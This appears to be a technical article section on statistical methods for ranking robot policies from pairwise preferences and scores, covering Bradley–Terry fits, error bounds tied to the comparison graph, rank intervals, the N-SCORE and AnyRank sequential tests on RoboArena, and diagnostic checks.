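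If a policy wins all five of its comparisons, its observed odds are 5 to 0, so its maximum likelihood score is infinite. But a policy only as good as its opponent would win all five about 3% of the time, and an exact 95% interval for the win rate runs from 48% to 100%.

A common fix is to add half a win to each side. The odds become 5.5 to 0.5, which gives log-odds of 2.4 and a win rate of 92%. The amount added is a choice, and here it strongly affects the estimate. Adding a whole win to each side gives log-odds of 1.8, and adding a tenth of a win gives 3.9. With 60 wins out of 100, adding half a win to each side changes the log-odds only from 0.405 to 0.401.

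Infinite scores can also affect whole groups. If A and B have never lost to C or D, the fit can always improve by moving the two groups' scores further apart. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves that the worst-case error is unlimited unless the true scores have a known bound, because very small probabilities are hard to estimate.

A different problem occurs when nobody has compared policies from one group with policies from the other. Suppose one laboratory compares A with B and another compares C with D. Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B leaves every prediction about these comparisons unchanged, so the data can't determine whether A is better than C. Software that penalises large scores will still print a complete ranking, but only by assuming that the two laboratories' policies have the same average score.

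With only a few comparisons between the groups, the ranking is possible but imprecise. If B and C are evenly matched and four comparisons between them are the only link between the groups, the standard error of the gap between the groups is at least 1 in log-odds. The 95% interval for B's win rate against C then runs from about 12% to 88%, however many comparisons each laboratory makes of its own policies.

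Return estimates based on a description of the policy have a similar problem when features outnumber comparisons. Suppose a judge prefers a fast, quiet run to a slow, noisy one. If both features differ by 1, this answer is evidence about the sum of the two weights but not about how to divide it between them. A penalty on the squared weights divides it equally, so a fast, noisy policy and a slow, quiet one get the same score. A prior that allows the weight for speed to vary twice as widely divides it 4 to 1 in favor of speed, so the fast, noisy policy scores clearly higher. Neither this answer nor more comparisons of fast, quiet runs with slow, noisy ones can show which division is right.

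### How quickly the error shrinks

For separate scores, Shah and colleagues relate the error to the comparison graph, which has a point for every policy and a line between any two that the judge has compared. With d policies and n comparisons, the maximum likelihood scores satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat s - s\rVert^2 \;\le\; c\,\frac{d}{\lambda_2\, n},$$

where the left side is the expected squared error added up over all policies. The constant c depends on the noise and on the largest possible score. The graph enters through λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix that records what share of the comparisons went to each pair. λ₂ is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces, and small if only a few comparisons hold it together.

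In a well-connected graph, 1/λ₂ is proportional to d, so the total squared error is of the order d²/n, or d/n per policy. Halving the typical error requires four times as many comparisons. If the number of policies doubles, keeping the same precision for each policy requires twice as many comparisons.

The next table applies this to seven nearly equal policies and 612 comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs in each design. It gives the standard error for the two policies whose gap is hardest to estimate.

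| Which pairs the judge compares | Standard error, log-odds | 95% interval for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.20 | 40–60% |
| Every policy with one common reference | 0.28 | 37–63% |
| Two groups joined by a single pair | 0.38 | 32–68% |
| A chain, each policy with its neighbours | 0.49 | 28–72% |

The disadvantage of a chain grows with the number of policies. Shah and colleagues show that the total squared error of a chain, or of two groups joined by a single pair, is at least of the order d³/n in the worst case. Their upper bound for both is d⁴/n, so the exact rate between these bounds is still unknown. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that bounds of this kind are not sharp in general. APRIL's sequence of best policies is also a chain, since the judge compares each new policy only with the current best. APRIL's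 estimate of the robot's total improvement is therefore less certain than its estimate of the improvement in the latest step.

Shah and colleagues also compared pairwise judgements with numerical ratings. The error shrinks at the same rate for both, apart from a constant factor, even though a pairwise judgement gives only a single bit. Which is better depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

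Their results assume that the formula for the judge's noise is correct, that the noise level is known, that answers are independent, and that the pairs were chosen before any answers came in. Active methods such as APRIL violate the last assumption.

When the score is a weighted sum of d features, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound that also covers comparisons of whole runs. If x_i is the difference between the descriptions of the two runs in comparison i, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

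$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big((\hat w - w)\cdot x_i\big)^2}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the typical error in the estimated utility gap over the pairs the judge has compared. This error shrinks with more comparisons even if some weights remain completely wrong. In the example with fast, quiet runs, more comparisons make the estimated gap between the two kinds of run accurate, but they never show how much of the gap comes from speed and how much from quietness.

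C also grows roughly exponentially with the largest utility gap the model allows. For comparisons of single actions, raising the limit on utility from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 30 times as large. When people compare whole runs, the limit grows with the number of steps, so the bound is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for planning a study.

An accurate fit on compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which picking the option with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the judge makes. This can happen when almost all comparisons involve the same few options, so the score of a rarely compared option stays noisy. They instead score each policy by the lowest value that any plausible set of weights gives it, and the loss then falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is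 the number of comparisons. In simulations of the same problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, the loss shrank under this method but not when picking the highest fitted score.

This guarantee also requires the comparisons to cover the features that distinguish the best policy. It assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and, when they compare whole runs, that the algorithm knows how actions change the robot's state. Zhu and colleagues leave for later work the case where the features change during training.

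If the judge follows the Plackett–Luce model, splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model still leads to the right weights as the number of rankings grows. Fitting the whole ranking at once is more precise, and in simulations the advantage was larger for rankings of nine options than of four.

### Intervals for scores and ranks

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the data alone. It draws a new set of comparisons at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, refits the scores, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of each policy's scores form its interval. This works reasonably well with plenty of data, but it can't account for results that haven't occurred yet. If a policy has won five out of five comparisons, every new set contains only wins for it, so the interval for its win rate has zero width.

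A posterior can handle this case because the prior allows for losses that the judge hasn't reported yet. If all win rates are equally likely beforehand, five wins out of five give a 98% probability that the policy wins more often than it loses. With a more sceptical prior, equivalent to nine earlier wins and nine earlier losses, the probability is 85%. With so little data, the prior should be reported alongside the posterior.

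Ranks need their own intervals, because a small error in a score can move a policy several places. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build these intervals by testing each machine-learning model against every other and counting how many are significantly better and how many significantly worse. Among seven robot policies, one that is significantly worse than one other and significantly better than two would have a rank interval from second to fifth.

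Running this many tests requires a correction. If all the policies were equally good, 21 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 66% chance of finding at least one false difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the tests. Each test is then run at the 0.24% level, and establishing a 60% win rate takes about 220 comparisons per pair instead of 92. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's method, which relaxes the threshold for the remaining tests each time one is significant, and apply it separately for each model.

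In simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were exactly equal, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Without exact ties, both methods contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time. When two models are equal, one comes out ahead in the data by chance, and it stays ahead in most of the bootstrap's resampled data sets. Closely matched robot policies could cause the same problem.

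### Stopping when the result looks good

Ordinary intervals assume that the number of comparisons is fixed in advance. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 comparisons of two equally good policies, checks the 95% interval after every 100, and stops as soon as it excludes one half. Each check has about a 5% chance of a false result, but the chance of at least one false result in ten checks is nearly 20%. With unlimited checks, a false result is certain eventually. Waiting for a posterior probability to reach 95% has the same effect when the two policies are exactly equal.

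N-SCORE is a test that allows checking after every run. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, designed it for comparing a new policy with an old one on any performance score between 0 and 1:

1. The evidence X starts at 1.
2. The robot runs both policies, which score r₁ (new) and r₀ (old).
3. The algorithm multiplies X by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier runs.
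4. If X reaches 1/α, the test stops and declares the new policy better. Otherwise it continues until the budget runs out.

For an error limit α of 5%, X must reach 20. If ξ is 0.5 and the policies score 0.8 and 0.5 in one trial, X grows by 15%. If they score 0.2 and 0.6 in the next trial, X shrinks by 20%.

The process resembles gambling. If the new policy is no better on average, each bet is fair at best. A gambler who starts with £1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20, a result known as Ville's inequality. This limit covers every moment of the game, so frequent checking does no harm. It applies to the chance of declaring the new policy better when it isn't. Snyder and colleagues word their theorem as a limit on the probability that a given declaration is wrong, a different quantity that also depends on how often new policies really are better.

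The same test can use a judge's preferences. If the preferred run scores 1 and the other scores 0, X grows by a factor of 1 + ξ after a win and shrinks by a factor of 1 − ξ after a loss. At a true win rate of 60%, the best ξ is 0.2, and X takes about 150 comparisons on average to reach 20. A one-sided test with the same error limit and a fixed number of comparisons also needs about 150 for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Being able to stop at any time therefore adds few comparisons here, although in practice the algorithm has to find a good ξ during the test.

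Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to scores from four RoboArena policies, with an overall error limit of 5%. N-SCORE separated all four after 1,419 runs. WSR, an earlier method that also allows early stopping, used 1,881 runs and still couldn't separate two of the policies.

More detailed scores saved even more runs than a better test did. On five tasks with a real robot, N-SCORE used 388 of the 500 available runs when each was scored only as a success or failure, and 286 when runs got partial credit for subtasks. In apple cutting, it detected a difference after 29 runs of each policy with partial credit, but 50 runs of each weren't enough with success or failure alone. WSR needed only 260 runs in total on the same partial-credit data, so N-SCORE isn't always the faster test.

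### Ranking several policies with AnyRank

AnyRank, the method that Badithela and colleagues propose, extends N-SCORE to whole rankings. It starts with a limit on the chance of making any mistake in the ranking, usually 10%, and treats this as a budget:

1. Before any runs, it divides the budget among the pairs of policies. It can give a larger share to pairs that look easy to separate, based on simulations or earlier tests.
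2. It chooses the next policy to run at random, but favours policies whose extra runs could settle a pair with a large share.
3. After each run, N-SCORE updates the evidence for the pairs involved.
4. When the evidence settles a pair, that pair's share passes to the pairs that remain.
5. Whenever the evaluator stops, AnyRank reports the order of the settled pairs and leaves the rest undecided.

Three policies form three pairs. With a total error budget of 30%, each pair starts with 10%, so its evidence has to reach 10. Once one pair is settled, the other two get 15% each and their threshold falls to 6.7. The last pair gets the full 30%, and its threshold is only 3.3. A Bonferroni correction would keep the threshold at 10 throughout. On four RoboArena policies, AnyRank needed about half as many runs as Bonferroni to produce a full ranking.

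Poor advance information can waste runs but doesn't invalidate the result. For RoboArena, Badithela and colleagues used a video model whose predictions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the real performance of the best six policies, and the guarantee still held. Good information helped surprisingly little, saving 9 of 204 runs in a towel-folding test.

The guarantee requires tasks and conditions to come from the same distribution throughout. A bumped camera or worn gripper could break this assumption. Badithela and colleagues checked the data for 34 policies and found no significant drift.

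They then compared AnyRank with the leaderboard's version of Bradley–Terry on the seven original policies. Here A to G are the policies in order of average progress, with A the best:

| Runs | Bradley–Terry | AnyRank |
|---|---|---|
| 2,450 | A, D, E, C, B, F, G | A, B and C above F; F above G |
| 5,106 | A, E, D, B, C, F, G | A to E above F; F above G |
| All available | not reported for these seven alone | also A above E |

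Even with all the data, AnyRank couldn't put B, C and D in order. This is unsurprising, because B and C differ by only 0.2 points. If progress scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, separating B and C with an ordinary 95% interval would take about 300,000 runs of each policy.

Bradley–Terry always gives a complete ranking, even when some policies have hardly any data. In a fit to 15 policies, one with only eight comparisons ranked fourth, with a score of 0.43 and a stated uncertainty of 0.74. AnyRank left that policy's position largely undetermined.

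### How often Bradley–Terry is wrong

The true averages of real policies are unknown, so Badithela and colleagues could measure error rates only in simulations. In one simulation, two of the five policies had the same success rate, and AnyRank ranked one above the other 4.5% of the time, within its limit of 5%. Plain Bradley–Terry almost always ranks one such policy above the other, so it is almost always wrong by this standard. The error is due more to reporting a ranking without uncertainty than to the fitted scores. In the same set of simulations, Bradley–Terry ranked the policies about as accurately as their average scores did.

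Adding bootstrap intervals to Bradley–Terry made the method conservative but slow. For policies with success rates of 20%, 35%, 45%, 65% and 90%, AnyRank found the full order after about 1,000 runs, while the bootstrap version had found it in only 60% of the simulations after 2,000 runs.

In a third simulation, one policy earned full marks 70% of the time and nothing otherwise, while another always scored 80% or 90%. The first has the lower average but wins 70% of the comparisons, so Bradley–Terry ranks it higher. With 1,000 comparisons and bootstrap intervals at the 5% level, RoboArena's task-aware version of Bradley–Terry gave a wrong order in five of six repetitions and no definite order in the sixth.

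This failure comes from the difference between win probability and average return. AnyRank ranks policies by their average performance scores, whereas Bradley–Terry ranks them by how often judges prefer each one. RoboArena's judges regularly gave two runs the same progress score and still clearly preferred one of them, so the two methods can disagree on real data even when both rankings are correct.

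In an example with four of the policies, Bradley–Terry ranked E above A after 1,200 runs, while AnyRank eventually ranked A above E. Badithela and colleagues conclude from this that there was a 90% chance that Bradley–Terry was wrong. But 90% is how often AnyRank's whole procedure avoids mistakes about average progress, not the probability that one particular claim about preferences is false.

The different target probably isn't the main explanation here, though, because Bradley–Terry also put A above E when it had more data. Between 2,450 and 5,106 runs, it reversed the order of B and C, and of D and E, even though it ranked by preferences both times. Small samples are the simplest explanation for these reversals. In the fit to 15 policies, B, C, D and E each had at least 750 comparisons, yet their scores were within 0.11 of each other, with a stated uncertainty of about 0.13 each.

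An evaluator who cares about preferences could run AnyRank on wins and losses instead of progress scores, but one of the method's inferences would then be unsafe. Once AnyRank has settled that A is better than B and B is better than C, it can infer that A is better than C. This inference always holds for averages, but it fails when preferences form a cycle.

### Checks to run before relying on an estimate

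One way to test the estimate is to fit it without some of the comparisons and check how well it predicts them. It's best to hold out every comparison that involves certain runs, since a run that appears in both sets makes the test too easy. With 100 held-out answers and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The final policy still needs fresh comparisons with the previous best, because accuracy on old runs is weak evidence of accuracy on the behaviour a search will find next, and a search tends to select policies that the estimate overrates.

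**Repeated questions.** Ask some questions again later, with the two runs in the opposite order. If the judge gives the better answer with probability q each time, independently, the two answers agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Agreement of 82% corresponds to a q of 90%, and agreement of 68% to a q of 80%. Except by luck, no estimate can correctly predict more than a fraction q of the judge's answers. Suppose the held-out accuracy is 70%. If q is 72%, the estimate is already close to that limit, and a better model would hardly help. If q is 90%, the likely causes of the gap are too few comparisons or features that miss what the judge cares about.

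A cycle is a set of three policies in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Some cycles are normal when policies are close. Seven policies form 35 sets of three, and deciding every comparison by coin flip would produce about nine cycles. Simulating answers from the fitted model for the same pairs shows how many cycles to expect. If the human answers contain clearly more, one score per policy isn't enough.

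**Sensitivity to the prior.** Refitting the estimate with the penalty halved, with it doubled, and with a different prior on the features shows how much the choice of policy depends on the prior. If the same policy still ranks first each time, the prior matters little for that decision. If the winner changes, the judge can compare the two winners side by side. The judge who likes fast, quiet runs, for example, would compare a fast, noisy run with a slow, quiet one.
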